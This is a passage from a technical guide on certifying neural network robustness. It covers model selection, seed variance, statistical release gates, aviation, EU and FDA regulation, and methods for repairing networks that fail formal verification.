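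The search depends on fast bounds ranking models in roughly the same order as complete verification does. How well they do so varies with the radius. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023), which introduced MTL-IBP, reports certified accuracy under both methods for its CIFAR-10 networks. At 8/255, fast bounds certified 34.64 per cent of images and branch and bound certified 35.44 per cent. At 2/255, the figures were 51.35 and 63.24 per cent, so the fast bounds missed about 12 points of certified accuracy.

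Kaulen and colleagues measured the agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The average was 0.76. At 8/255 every method scored above 0.8, but for the ten MTL-IBP models at 2/255 the correlation was only 0.33, which could easily be chance. These figures also cover only models already selected using the fast bounds. Nobody knows how many models with poor fast bounds would have done well under complete verification.

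At small radii, a team should therefore add an intermediate step. It can run branch and bound on the 20 most promising models, including some just behind the front, for up to 20 seconds per image on 300 validation images. This takes at most about 33 hours and gives a better shortlist for the long runs.

### Why average radius misleads for smoothed classifiers

Randomised smoothing gives each image its own certified radius. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) explain in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* why the average of these radii is a poor target for tuning. The radius rises very steeply as the vote approaches 100 per cent, so a slight improvement on an easy image can add more to the average than certifying a hard one.

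Their example has two equally common classes and noise of σ = 1. One classifier always gives the same answer, so it is right on half the images with a unanimous vote. The other gets 90 per cent of the vote for the right class on every image. The average radius ranks them differently depending on the number of noisy copies:

| Noisy copies | Always the same answer | 90% of the vote everywhere |
|---|---|---|
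| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

With 100,000 copies, the useless classifier has an average certified radius of about 1.9, while the good one has about 1.28. Certified accuracy at a radius of 1 ranks them correctly, with 50 per cent for the useless classifier and 100 per cent for the good one. The problem also occurs on CIFAR-10, where the training methods developed using average certified radius all did worse on hard images than plain training with noise. A team should tune for certified accuracy at the radius in its specification and keep the number of copies fixed.

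### Tuning on the test set

Most published results in certified training come from models that researchers tuned on the same images they used for the final score. *Expressive Losses* acknowledges this and calls it seemingly standard practice. *CTBENCH* and the main experiments of Kaulen and colleagues also follow it to keep results comparable.

As with any reused test set, the scores are then likely to be too high. If 300 networks all had a true certified accuracy of 64 per cent, their measured scores on 10,000 test images would each vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.48 points, and the best of 300 independent scores would be about 1.4 points too high. The actual bias should be smaller, because networks tend to fail on the same images. In *CTBENCH*, six MNIST networks trained with different methods all certified the same 9,743 of 10,000 images at a radius of 0.1. If their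 failures had been independent, all six would have certified only about 9,062 images in common.

To test the effect directly, Kaulen and colleagues set aside a random 20 per cent of the CIFAR-10 training images, repeated the search on these and measured the resulting models on the test set. The fronts tuned on the test set dominated those tuned on held-out images for every method at 2/255, and almost always at 8/255. The researchers conclude that published figures substantially overestimate performance on new data.

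The direction of this result is convincing, but the size of the gap is harder to interpret. The networks in the held-out experiment had a fifth fewer training images, and Kaulen and colleagues do not mention retraining them on the full set, so some of the gap may come from having less data. In one experiment, *Expressive Losses* chose the trade-off weight on held-out images, retrained on all the training data and then ran the test. SABR still beat its originally published result on both measures. A weakness of this experiment is that the other hyperparameters came from earlier tuning on the test set.

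A search can also overfit its held-out validation data. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) reanalysed a large collection of tuning experiments and found that this happened more often than people had assumed, usually mildly but occasionally severely. The winning model's validation score is therefore also too optimistic, and the team needs a third set of images for the certificate. If the team had to use that set more than once, the earlier formulas for reusing a test set give the size it would need.

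### How much the seed matters

A random seed determines a network's starting weights and the order of its training data. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks on MNIST that differed only in the seed. They stopped each run when test accuracy reached 99.4 per cent, then ran α,β-CROWN on the first 100 test images with five minutes per image:

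| Radius | Mean share proved robust | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |

The standard deviation was 0.057 points for clean accuracy, about 500 times smaller than the 28.9 points for certified accuracy at radius 0.007. One therefore couldn't tell from clean accuracy that some of these networks were far easier to certify than others.

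The random choice of 100 images can explain a spread of about 5 points at most, so the differences between seeds are real. But they look large because of the radius chosen. Between 0.006 and 0.008, the mean falls by about 30 points for every 0.001 of radius, so a spread of 28.9 points corresponds to networks whose limits differ by roughly 0.001, or a quarter of a brightness step. The seeds would agree at a much smaller radius, where nearly all the proofs would succeed, and at a much larger one, where nearly all would fail.

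The training method matters even more. Le and Cao used ordinary training and a single four-layer architecture. *CTBENCH* trained its certified networks with three seeds each, and the standard deviation of certified accuracy ranged from 0.03 to 0.68 points across 30 combinations of method and benchmark. On MNIST at a radius of 0.1, which is 14 times the radius Le and Cao used, the standard deviation never exceeded 0.10 points. Three runs are too few for a precise estimate, but 30 such small values are unlikely to be due to chance.

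Le and Cao compare their spread with the gains of 2 to about 10 points reported in 11 papers, and call those gains unconvincing. That conclusion doesn't follow, because the 11 papers include SABR and LipNeXt, whose networks are trained to be certifiable. Their advice to report uncertainty is still good, because smaller gains are in doubt. AD-CERT's lead of 0.65 points over CC-Dist, for example, is about as large as the variation between seeds. Single runs also tend to overstate a method's accuracy. In 23 of the 30 *CTBENCH* combinations, the headline certified accuracy is above the three-seed average, by up to 0.67 points.

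Le and Cao argue that a team should not simply keep the best seed, because this treats luck as a hyperparameter and the luck may not carry over to new data. They split their 100 images into halves and compared the networks' results on each. On MNIST the correlation between halves was at least 0.966, so a network that did well on one half also did well on the other. On a second dataset, photographs of Mars that may show frost, it fell as low as 0.311. The frost networks' results varied much less, with a standard deviation of about 5 to 6 points at most radii, so much of the difference between them could be chance, which would not carry over from one half to the other.

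Their objection is right for a paper that compares training methods, where the best of ten seeds misrepresents a method's usual performance. But a development team releases one network, and the certificate covers that network. The team may choose the best seed as long as it evaluates the chosen network on images it didn't use to make the choice.

### A selection protocol

With 60,000 labelled images, for example, a team could use 40,000 for training, 10,000 for validation and 10,000 for certification, and then proceed as follows:

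1. Write down the rule for choosing among models on the front, including any minimum accuracies that the release gate will demand.
2. Search for the front on the validation images, using cheap bounds, and check the shortlist with short runs of branch and bound.
3. Retrain the two or three best settings with at least five seeds each.
4. Compare all these networks on the validation images with a short time limit, the same for each, and choose one by the rule.
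5. Run the complete verifier with a long time limit on the certification images, once, for the chosen network only.

The team could also use the winning settings to train a new network on the training and validation images together, which provides 25 per cent more data. But no validation images would then remain for comparing networks trained from different seeds.

If certified accuracy differs by many points between seeds in the fourth step, the team should also measure it at slightly smaller and larger radii. A steep fall as the radius grows means the required radius is close to the limit of what the verifier can prove for these networks. Certified training is then likely to help more than trying other seeds.

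The report on the chosen model should include two intervals. The first is for the chosen network's certified accuracy on new images. If the verifier certifies 6,400 of 10,000 certification images, the Clopper–Pearson bound supports a certified accuracy of at least 63.2 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. The second is for the training procedure's mean certified accuracy, which is what the team can expect on average when it trains again. Five seeds with a mean of 64.0 per cent and a standard deviation of 0.4 points give a 95 per cent interval for the mean of 63.5 to 64.5 per cent. For Le and Cao's ten networks at radius 0.007, the same calculation gives roughly 34 to 75 per cent.

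## Deciding whether a model may be released

The final verifier run sorts the certification images into three groups: those it proved, those the network misclassifies or that have a known counterexample, and those it left undecided. A release gate is a rule, fixed before that run, for deciding from the number of images in each group whether to release, repair or reject the network.

A team has to set its release rule before it sees the results, because under pressure it can argue for almost any result afterwards. In the second issue of its Concept Paper on machine learning (March 2024), EASA likewise asks applicants to state acceptable levels of robustness and stability in their planning documents. EASA prescribes no figures because the right levels depend on the use.

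### What the gate has to fix

A gate for an image classifier might look like this:

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Network | the exact file that will run on the device, with its checksum |
| Specification | correct class, unchanged for all changes of up to 2/255 per pixel value |
| Inputs | 1,000 random certification images, used for nothing else |
| Requirement | certified accuracy of at least 60% with 95% confidence |
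| Verifier | name, version, settings and hardware; 1,000 seconds per image |
| Undecided inputs | count as failures |
| Second step | one rerun of the undecided inputs with 10,000 seconds each |
| Exceptions | head of safety only, in writing, for at most three months |

The first entry matters because developers often compress a network after training, for example by storing its parameters with fewer digits. EASA wants applicants to assess how such steps affect the model's behaviour. A proof about the uncompressed network doesn't apply to the compressed one, so the release checks should be run on the compressed file.

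*Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2023), a proposal from the aviation company Xwing, lists what determines a network's output: the training code, the initial weights, the training data, the code that runs the finished network, and the input. All but the input stay fixed in use, so a team can keep a versioned record of them. The Xwing engineers would ideally have an independent party collect the certification images. They want these images at least to come from different flights than the training images, since two frames from one flight can be nearly identical.

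The threshold should depend on how much harm a wrong answer does in the application and what else would catch it. It also has to be realistic. The best ReLU networks described earlier reach a certified accuracy of about 65 per cent on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, so a threshold of 90 per cent on that task would reject all of them. If the application needs 90 per cent, the team should not rely on such a classifier there, and lowering the threshold would hide this problem.

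Anisetti and colleagues give an example in which a neural network that detects malware must meet three conditions for release. The training data had to be free of planted samples, the training process had to use randomised smoothing and adversarial training, and the detector had to catch more than 95 per cent of malware samples that an attack had altered. The data passed. The process failed because it used neither technique, and the detector caught none of the altered samples. Checking the process helped to explain why the detector failed, but it makes a poor condition for release, because a detector that resists attack is just as useful whatever method produced it. A detector could also meet the 95 per cent requirement because the attacks used to test it were weak.

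### All specifications or a share of them

When a rule directly describes a hazard, the release gate should normally require every proof to succeed. For example, ACAS Xu's property 3 forbids "clear of conflict" when an aircraft is approaching head-on, so a counterexample is a situation in which the system gives dangerous advice. The team can respond by changing the network or, as happened with property 2, concluding that the rule was wrong, but it shouldn't average the failure with nine other properties that hold.

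For local robustness at sampled images, the release gate has to require the model to be robust at a minimum share of the images rather than all of them, because no known classifier of natural photographs is robust at every one and the sample only serves to estimate a rate.

A network can have an acceptable overall certified accuracy and still fail on one kind of image. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 images show stop signs. A network that fails on all 50 can still reach 62 per cent overall if the verifier proves 620 of the other 950. Gariel and colleagues therefore suggest separate limits on errors for particular situations, such as an intruding aircraft at close range. The smaller the group, the further its measured rate must exceed the required one. With 50 images, the verifier must prove 37, or 74 per cent, to show with 95 per cent confidence that certified accuracy is at least 60 per cent. A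 team that cares about stop signs should therefore collect more images of them for the release test.

A network must pass every condition to be released, so adding conditions raises the chance that a good network fails one by bad luck, but not the chance that a bad network is released.

### Cheap checks first

The team should first confirm that the checksum matches and that the specification file describes the intended inputs. It should then follow the usual order of testing the model on the unaltered images, running attacks and running the verifier, stopping as soon as the outcome is certain.

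With 1,000 images, the example gate requires 626 proofs. Once 375 images have failed, at most 625 proofs are possible, so the team can stop. Failures often reach 375 before the verifier has started. Stopping early doesn't affect the statistics, because the remaining images cannot change the decision.

### A gate that fails by six images

Suppose the gate in the table produces these results:

| Result | Images |
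|---|---|
| Correct and proved robust | 620 |
| Misclassified or refuted | 290 |
| Undecided after 1,000 seconds | 90 |

The release gate requires a certified accuracy of at least 60 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. The model's measured certified accuracy is 62 per cent, or 620 out of 1,000 inputs, but the Clopper–Pearson lower limit is 59.4 per cent, so the model fails the gate. It would have passed with six more proofs.

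The team could have foreseen this problem. A network whose true certified accuracy is 62 per cent has only a 36 per cent chance of getting at least 626 proofs out of 1,000. To give such a network an 80 per cent chance, the gate would have needed about 3,700 images. Before fixing the sample size, a team should use its validation results to estimate how likely its network is to pass.

### What to do with the undecided inputs

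The rule for undecided inputs alone can reverse the outcome:

| Rule for the 90 undecided images | Measured rate | Lower limit | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 620 of 1,000 = 62.0% | 59.4% | fails |
| Leave out | 620 of 910 = 68.1% | 65.5% | passes |
| Count as successes | 710 of 1,000 = 71.0% | 68.5% | passes |

The release gate supports its intended claim only if properties that the verifier neither proves nor refutes count as failures. Leaving them out can raise a model's score just because the verifier stopped without an answer. The competition's vision transformers would have got a perfect score this way, because α,β-CROWN refuted none of their properties.

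The undecided images can help the team decide what to try next. If all 90 were robust, the rate would be 71 per cent, so the network may well be good enough. If the proved and undecided images had totalled 573 or fewer, the team could have concluded with 95 per cent confidence that the true robust accuracy was below 60 per cent, and more computing time would have been pointless.

If the release gate requires every specification to be proved, a single undecided one blocks the release. The team can then split that specification's input range and try to prove each part separately. If a part stays undecided, the team can exclude it from the system's permitted use, provided that a fallback, such as a lookup table or a person, handles those inputs.

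### More time, more data or another network

The team with 620 proofs has three ways forward.

**A longer time limit** would have to yield six more proofs from the 90 unresolved images. At 10,000 seconds each, rerunning them takes at most 10.4 days on one machine and needs no new labels. The statistical guarantee still holds, even though this is a second attempt on the same data. If the network's true robust accuracy is below 60 per cent, the chance that 626 or more of 1,000 random images are truly robust and correctly classified is below 5 per cent. A sound verifier cannot prove more images than are truly robust and correctly classified, however long it runs. Switching to another verifier is also allowed for a claim about robust accuracy, but every extra tool brings its own bugs, and the temptation to accept a false proof is greatest when only six are missing.

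The log of the first run gives some idea of whether a longer run will find more proofs. It probably will if proofs were still arriving in the last few minutes before the time limit, but probably won't if nearly all of them arrived within the first ten seconds.

With a sample of 1,700 new images, the lower limit reaches the gate's 60 per cent only if at least 1,054 of them, or 62 per cent, are proved. A network whose true rate is 62 per cent would therefore pass only about half the time. Giving it an 80 per cent chance of passing again takes about 3,700 images. The true rate may also be lower than 62 per cent.

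**Retraining.** A network needs a true certified accuracy of about 64 per cent to have roughly an 80 per cent chance of passing with 1,000 images. A gain of two points is within the range that better tuning achieved for several methods. The retrained network is a new candidate, so it needs either fresh certification images or a set large enough for reuse.

The longer run seems the best first step, and the example gate allows for it. If it fails, retraining is probably a better use of effort than collecting thousands of labels for a network that at best barely meets the requirement.

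### Adding data until the gate passes

Adding 700 new images to the original 1,000 and testing all 1,700 together invalidates the guarantee, though it requires fewer new images than a fresh sample of 1,700. The team would have stopped at 1,000 if the result had been good, so the extra images give the model a second chance to pass by luck.

A network whose true certified accuracy is just below 60 per cent has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing a single test. If the team tests it on 1,000 images and, after each failure, adds another 1,000 and retests on all the images so far, the chance of passing is about 13 per cent within five tests and about 17 per cent within ten.

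Even if the second test uses only new images, two independent tests at 5 per cent give a bad network a 9.75 per cent chance of passing at least one of them. A gate that allows a second sample should therefore divide the 5 per cent error in advance, for example into 2.5 per cent for each test. The first test then requires 631 proofs out of 1,000 instead of 626, and the second needs about 2,350 images instead of 1,700 to pass a network measured at 62 per cent.

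### Who may grant an exception

A team will eventually want to release a network that has failed its release checks. The release rules should name the person who can allow this, and that person should not be responsible for the delivery date. In the traditional scheme that Anisetti and colleagues describe, an authority defines the checks and an accredited laboratory carries them out. A small company can divide the work the same way by having one person write the checks and another run them.

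The exception should restrict how the network is used without changing the recorded result. A classifier that fell six proofs short might be allowed into a trial in which a person confirms every decision, with permission that expires on a set date. The record should still read "failed, released under exception", because otherwise the next team to inherit the model will assume that 60 per cent has been established.

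### Aviation

EASA's learning-assurance process gives the most detailed official description of where such evidence belongs. In this W-shaped process, the applicant sets requirements, trains the model and verifies it, then implements it on the aircraft's hardware and verifies it again. The process ends with an independent check, which EASA's Guillaume Soudain called "a final gate" in Aviation Week's *Certifying Artificial Intelligence Is Key To Automating Air Mobility*.

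The Concept Paper distinguishes between the stability of the learning algorithm, the stability of the trained model, and robustness. The applicant has to analyse the stability of the learning algorithm, including the effect of random starting weights, so the comparison of several seeds would be relevant evidence. The trained model must also be stable under ordinary disturbances, such as sensor noise, throughout its intended operating conditions. Robustness concerns adverse conditions, so the applicant should test snow and fog, inputs outside the intended range, and adversarial cases.

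EASA calls formal methods "promising" as a way to meet the robustness objective but treats proofs as optional. It notes that current methods appear limited to local evaluations. It also suggests using formal methods to search for adversarial inputs and adding these to the training data.

The applicant also has to give a bound on how far performance in operation may fall below performance in development. One classical bound, which holds with probability 1 − δ, uses the VC dimension d, a measure of how flexible a family of models is, and the number n of training examples:

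gap < √((d·ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n).

With d equal to one million, ten million examples and δ = 0.05, this bound allows a gap of 55 percentage points, which is too large to be useful. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too large for neural networks and points instead to bounds computed from a separate test set. It adds that improving the model after the test may invalidate the test set, so the applicant may need a new one.

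These are guidelines, and binding rules are still to come. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07). AINonline's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026, but EASA's September 2026 list of its AI work does not include one. EASA (2026) also took comments until 12 August on a proposed third issue of the Concept Paper, which adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate with little or no human supervision.

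The industry standard is also unfinished. SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, are writing it jointly, and it will be called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. The committee's August 2025 slides, SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave a publication target of June 2026, but EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists a draft, now due on 31 December 2026. The draft covers models that are trained on labelled data and stop learning before use. It applies only to functions up to assurance level C, two levels below the one for functions whose failure could be catastrophic. EUROCAE's description of the work does not mention formal proof.

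A verifier can itself come under scrutiny. In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) argues that an AI-based tool may not need qualification (official acceptance of the tool) if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs, but that it should be qualified if a safety-related activity relies on unverified outputs. The paper is about AI tools, but the reasoning also applies to verifiers. A verifier that writes out a proof for a separate checker might therefore be easier to use in an application than a faster one that doesn't.

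### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. The European Commission's *Article 15* page summarises two duties that directly affect the release decision. The provider must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and which metrics were used, and must take measures against attacks, including adversarial examples.

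These duties do not apply yet because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment dated 8 July 2026, postponed them. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside products covered by Annex I.

The Act sets no numerical threshold for "appropriate". It relies on harmonised standards, and a system that conforms to them is presumed to comply. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management. *Article 15* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings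 in the provisions. For now, a provider has to choose a measure and justify it. Certified accuracy would be reasonable evidence of resistance to small adversarial changes, though Article 15 does not require a proof.

The Act applies to some products through the law of their own sector. For aircraft this is aviation law, which is why EASA drafted its own specifications. The 2026 amendment also moved machinery to its own sector's rules. According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a commentary on the change, the Commission must now write the high-risk requirements into the machinery regulation.

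### Medical devices and ISO/IEC 24029-2

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the maker of an AI-enabled medical device submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. Under FDA guidance finalised in December 2024, the plan describes the intended changes, sets out a protocol for developing and testing them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can introduce those changes without a new application if they pass the protocol's tests. In effect, the FDA approves the criteria for release in advance. The evidence is mainly performance on test data, measured against preset criteria, and the FDA does not expect formal proof.

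The standard ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, describes how to use formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks, from design through validation to operation. It is voluntary and sets no pass mark, so a team that follows it still has to decide what share of proofs must succeed. A newer draft, ISO/IEC 42119-3, covers the verification of AI systems more broadly, including by formal methods.

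| Document | When evidence is due | Formal proof |
|---|---|---|
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 02 | planning, after training, after implementation | accepted, not required |
| ED-324 / ARP6983 (draft) | during development | not in the public description |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | before sale and throughout use | unmentioned |
| FDA change control plans | with the application, then at each planned change | not an expected method |
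| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | design to operation | its subject, but use is voluntary |

### Have proofs ever decided a release?

There appears to be no public case of an authority approving a product, or a company releasing one, based on neural-network verification results. The closest is the 2023 project in which EASA and Collins Aerospace applied formal methods to the bearing-life network. They showed that proofs and statistical techniques could help check data quality, stability, robustness and intended behaviour. But this was a research demonstration, the network's estimates were for maintenance on the ground, and the partners concluded that the tools needed to scale better. EASA's *MLEAP Final Report*, from a later research project, still describes practicable means of compliance as an area for further research.

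In ACAS Xu, the most studied example, a counterexample led the developers to plan a correction. This use of certification during development may be more common than the public record suggests, since companies seldom publish their release evidence.

Gariel and colleagues left formal proof out of their framework, which they applied to a network that detects other aircraft in camera images. Verifiers did not scale to the networks they needed, and nobody could formally specify a property such as "works in all weather". They also thought an adversary could not alter large parts of an image of open sky. Better verifiers address only the problem of scale. For a camera system, statistical tests on well-chosen data will probably remain the main evidence, with proofs limited to small disturbances or to components with few inputs.

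A team that wants to submit proofs has little precedent, so it should show the authority its specification, its rule for undecided inputs and its choice of verifier before the final run. EASA's paper for the Asia-Pacific authorities recommends early, non-binding technical discussions to avoid "late surprises in certification".

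## Repairing a model that fails

When a network fails its release gate, the team should find the cause before changing anything. A counterexample shows that the network violates the specification, but either one may be wrong. An undecided result may mean only that the verifier's bounds are too loose or its time limit is too short.

### Diagnosis

In ACAS Xu, the counterexample to property 8 exposed a fault in the network, but property 2 itself turned out to be wrong. *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2024) still tests repair methods on the 35 networks that violate property 2. That is reasonable for comparing methods, but a development team that repaired these networks to satisfy property 2 would be removing behaviour that experts consider acceptable.

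Undecided results can be harder to diagnose. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) studied a controller for a simulated car. The controller did nothing unsafe in 1,000 simulated runs, yet the verifier reported a possible violation after three time steps. Those runs show only, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below 0.3 per cent, so the controller may have a rare fault, or the verifier may have overestimated where the car can go. The paper does not settle this. The repair took 42 seconds and changed the controller's action in 39 small cells of its input space, after which the proof succeeded.

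| Finding | Next step |
|---|---|
| An expert accepts the output on the counterexample, or the altered image really shows another class | Correct the specification and verify again |
| Undecided, attacks find nothing, and proofs were still arriving near the time limit | Tighten the verification with more time, finer splits or another verifier |
| A few genuine counterexamples of one kind | Fine-tune on them or use provable repair |
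| Genuine counterexamples of many kinds, or nearly every input undecided | Retrain, probably with certified training |
| Failures confined to a region that a fallback can handle | Restrict the model's use |

Weakening the specification is the easiest way to make a failing model pass, so the team should do it only for a reason it would have accepted before the failure.

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes a restriction of use for ACAS Xu. If the verifier cannot confirm the required property for a box of inputs, the system stores the original lookup table's entries for that box. It treats undecided boxes like refuted ones, so a weak verifier makes the system larger but not less safe.

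### The counterexample loop

The commonest repair is to train on the failures:

1. Attack the network, and run the verifier where the attacks fail, to collect counterexamples.
2. Label each one with the correct output and set some aside for testing.
3. Add the others to the training data and fine-tune.
4. Check accuracy on ordinary validation inputs, and count the inputs that were right before and are wrong now.
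5. Verify again. If new counterexamples appear, return to step 2 and keep the old ones in the training data.

This loop may never end, even for a model with one parameter. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, use a model that outputs θ − x and must not go below zero for any x from 0 to 1. Any θ of at least 1 is a solution. The loop starts at θ = 0, and each repair raises θ just enough to fix the counterexamples found so far. If the verifier returns the worst counterexample, x = 1, a single repair is enough. But most verifiers stop at the first counterexample they find, which could produce this sequence:

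| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterexample x, and θ after the repair | 0.167 | 0.250 | 0.300 | 0.333 | 0.417 |

The value in round N is 1/2 − 1/(N + 2), so θ never reaches 0.5.

Boetius and colleagues prove that the loop always ends for linear models and single ReLU units if the verifier returns worst counterexamples and the specification has a suitable form. They show that the loop can run forever on a network whose specification covers an unbounded set of inputs. They do not settle whether it always ends for ordinary networks with bounded input sets, which is the usual case.

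In the experiments, the loop usually finished. On the MNIST and ACAS Xu networks, stopping at the first counterexample was mostly faster overall, because finding the worst one took more time than it saved by reducing the number of rounds. Searching with an attack before calling the verifier saved further time. A team can therefore use ordinary tools for the loop, but it should limit the number of rounds in advance.

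The loop can also stop without a proof when attacks no longer find counterexamples but the verifier can neither prove nor disprove the property. This often happened with the adversarially trained networks described earlier.

### Damage elsewhere

Fine-tuning can introduce new errors because it adjusts weights that the network also uses for other inputs. In *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) fine-tuned the 13,350-parameter ACAS Xu network that violates property 8, and stopped the run after 78 minutes. The network then misclassified 650 of 5,466 inputs that it had previously classified correctly. Even on the inputs sampled for the repair, errors rose from 3 to 181.

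Fine-tuning a network to repair it is much riskier without the original training data, which a team may lack if the network came from outside. In Fu and Li (2021), *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, fine-tuning a digit classifier on 50 misclassified digits cut its test accuracy from 98.0 to 67.0 per cent, while retraining on those digits and the original data raised it to 98.7 per cent. A team that has the original data should therefore mix old examples into every round of fine-tuning.

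### Repair as a constraint on a weight

Provable repair replaces training steps with conditions that the new weights must meet. Take the example margin from the section on verifiers, with its constant lowered to 0.9 and one weight written as w:

m(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − w·ReLU(x + 1) + 0.9, for x from −1 to 1.

The original weight is w = 1, which gives a margin of −0.1 at x = 0. Suppose the team wants a margin of at least 0.1 there. At x = 0 the margin equals 0.9 − w, so the requirement is

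0.9 − w ≥ 0.1, or w ≤ 0.8.

The smallest sufficient change is from 1 to 0.8.

The same method can repair the whole range. The margin is a straight line from x = −1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, so it is at least 0.1 everywhere if it is at least 0.1 at x = −1, 0 and 1. The margins at these points are 0.9, 0.9 − w and 2.9 − 2w. With w = 0.8 they are 0.9, 0.1 and 1.3, which proves the property for every input in the range. The repair also raised the margin at x = 1 from 0.9 to 1.3, although the property already held there.

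In a real network, a linear-programming solver finds the smallest total change to one layer's weights that satisfies all the conditions. If the conditions contradict each other, the solver proves that no change to that layer's weights can satisfy them, which fine-tuning cannot do.

The method works directly only for the last layer. Changing an earlier weight also changes which units are active, so the output no longer depends linearly on that weight. Sotoudeh and Thakur avoid this by using two copies of the network. One keeps the old weights and determines which units are active, while the other uses the new weights to compute the output. The output is then linear in the weights of any single layer of the second copy. This doubles the number of parameters, and Fu and Li point out that the output can now jump where the set of active units changes.

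This repair took 21.2 seconds on the property 8 network, which still gave correct outputs for all 5,466 inputs it had handled correctly before. However, the method could handle only two-dimensional slices of the five-dimensional input space, and the guarantee covered only the ten slices the researchers had chosen. The repaired network still violated property 8 on 290 of 5,466 counterexamples outside those slices.

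Sotoudeh and Thakur also repaired SqueezeNet, an image classifier with 727,626 parameters, on 752 photographs chosen because networks often misclassify them. Their provable repair corrected all of them in 8.5 minutes and lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 5.3 points. Fine-tuning took 1.5 to 2.5 hours and lowered accuracy by 13 to 15 points. The provable repair figures are for the best of ten layers, and trying all ten one after another took over four hours.

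### Local patches

REASSURE, Fu and Li's method, leaves the old weights alone and adds a small patch network. It relies on the fact that a ReLU network is linear on each region of inputs where the same units are active. In their example, the output

y = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) + ReLU(2x₁ − x₂)

must stay between 0 and 2 for inputs between 0 and 1, but at (0.9, 0.9) it is 2.6. Both units are active there, and in that region the patch adds −(x₁ + x₂)/2. This lowers the output to 1.7 at the faulty point and keeps it at 2 or below throughout the region. A second component switches the patch off just outside the region. If the switch is steep enough, regions that do not touch the patched one keep exactly the same output, and no neighbouring region that met the specification starts to violate it.

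On a simplified collision-avoidance network with about 3,000 parameters, REASSURE repaired all 87 faulty regions in 2.5 seconds, and accuracy fell from 97.9 to 97.8 per cent. Sotoudeh and Thakur's method took 26 seconds on the same task and left accuracy at 85.6 per cent. But each REASSURE patch adds about 66 parameters, so the 87 patches add about 5,700, nearly twice as many as the original network had.

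Local patches also generalise little. Fu and Li patched 100 misclassified digits from a test set of 10,000, and test accuracy rose from 98.0 to 99.0 per cent. The patched digits account for the whole gain, so the patches brought no net improvement on the rest of the test set.

### Conflicting evidence on side effects

*Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks* introduces a rival method, PatchPro, which adds patches for whole regions of a specification. Its experiment on the 35 ACAS Xu networks, with 300 units each, gave every method 500 counterexamples per network. It then tested the repaired networks on 5,000 other counterexamples and 5,000 separate test inputs:

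| Method | Other counterexamples fixed | Test inputs with a changed advisory | Time per network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sotoudeh and Thakur | 97.3% | 88.8% | 4 s |
| REASSURE | 92.2% | 85.1% | 541 s |
| PatchPro | 100% | 0% | 21 s |

The first two rows show larger side effects than the methods' inventors measured. The REASSURE result also seems to conflict with a theorem, unless the switch was not steep enough or most of the test inputs lay close to the patched regions. The comparison comes from the developers of a competing method, who may have used the older methods less skilfully than their own. A team should measure side effects on its own inputs whichever method it chooses.

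The same paper shows that correcting a point does not make its neighbourhood robust. Sotoudeh and Thakur's method corrected all 1,000 attacked digits for one MNIST network, but AutoAttack then found new counterexamples within 0.1 of every original digit. The network patched by PatchPro withstood AutoAttack on all 1,000 digits and on 98.3 per cent of separate test digits. The latter figure is surprisingly high for patches on an ordinary network, so, as with the MeanSparse defence, it needs to be confirmed by an adaptive attack or a proof before a team relies on it.

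Patching can also produce a network that the verifier cannot check. Kresse and colleagues applied REASSURE to a cruise controller but could not certify the result because their verifier did not support the patched architecture. Before choosing a repair method, the team should confirm that its verifier supports the architecture the method produces.

### Methods from 2026

*Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different property, fairness, which requires the decision to stay the same when only a protected attribute, such as gender or age, changes. Its method, ProF, first trains the network to narrow the interval bounds on its last hidden layer. A solver then finds the smallest change to the output layer that provably makes the decision for each person in the repair set independent of the protected attribute.

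They tested it on networks of various sizes from earlier verification work, with 100 people in each repair set. The averages over nine tasks were:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Repair set with unfair decisions | 9.22% | 0% |
| Full dataset with unfair decisions | 10.56% | 0.43% |
| Accuracy | 79.13% | 76.86% |

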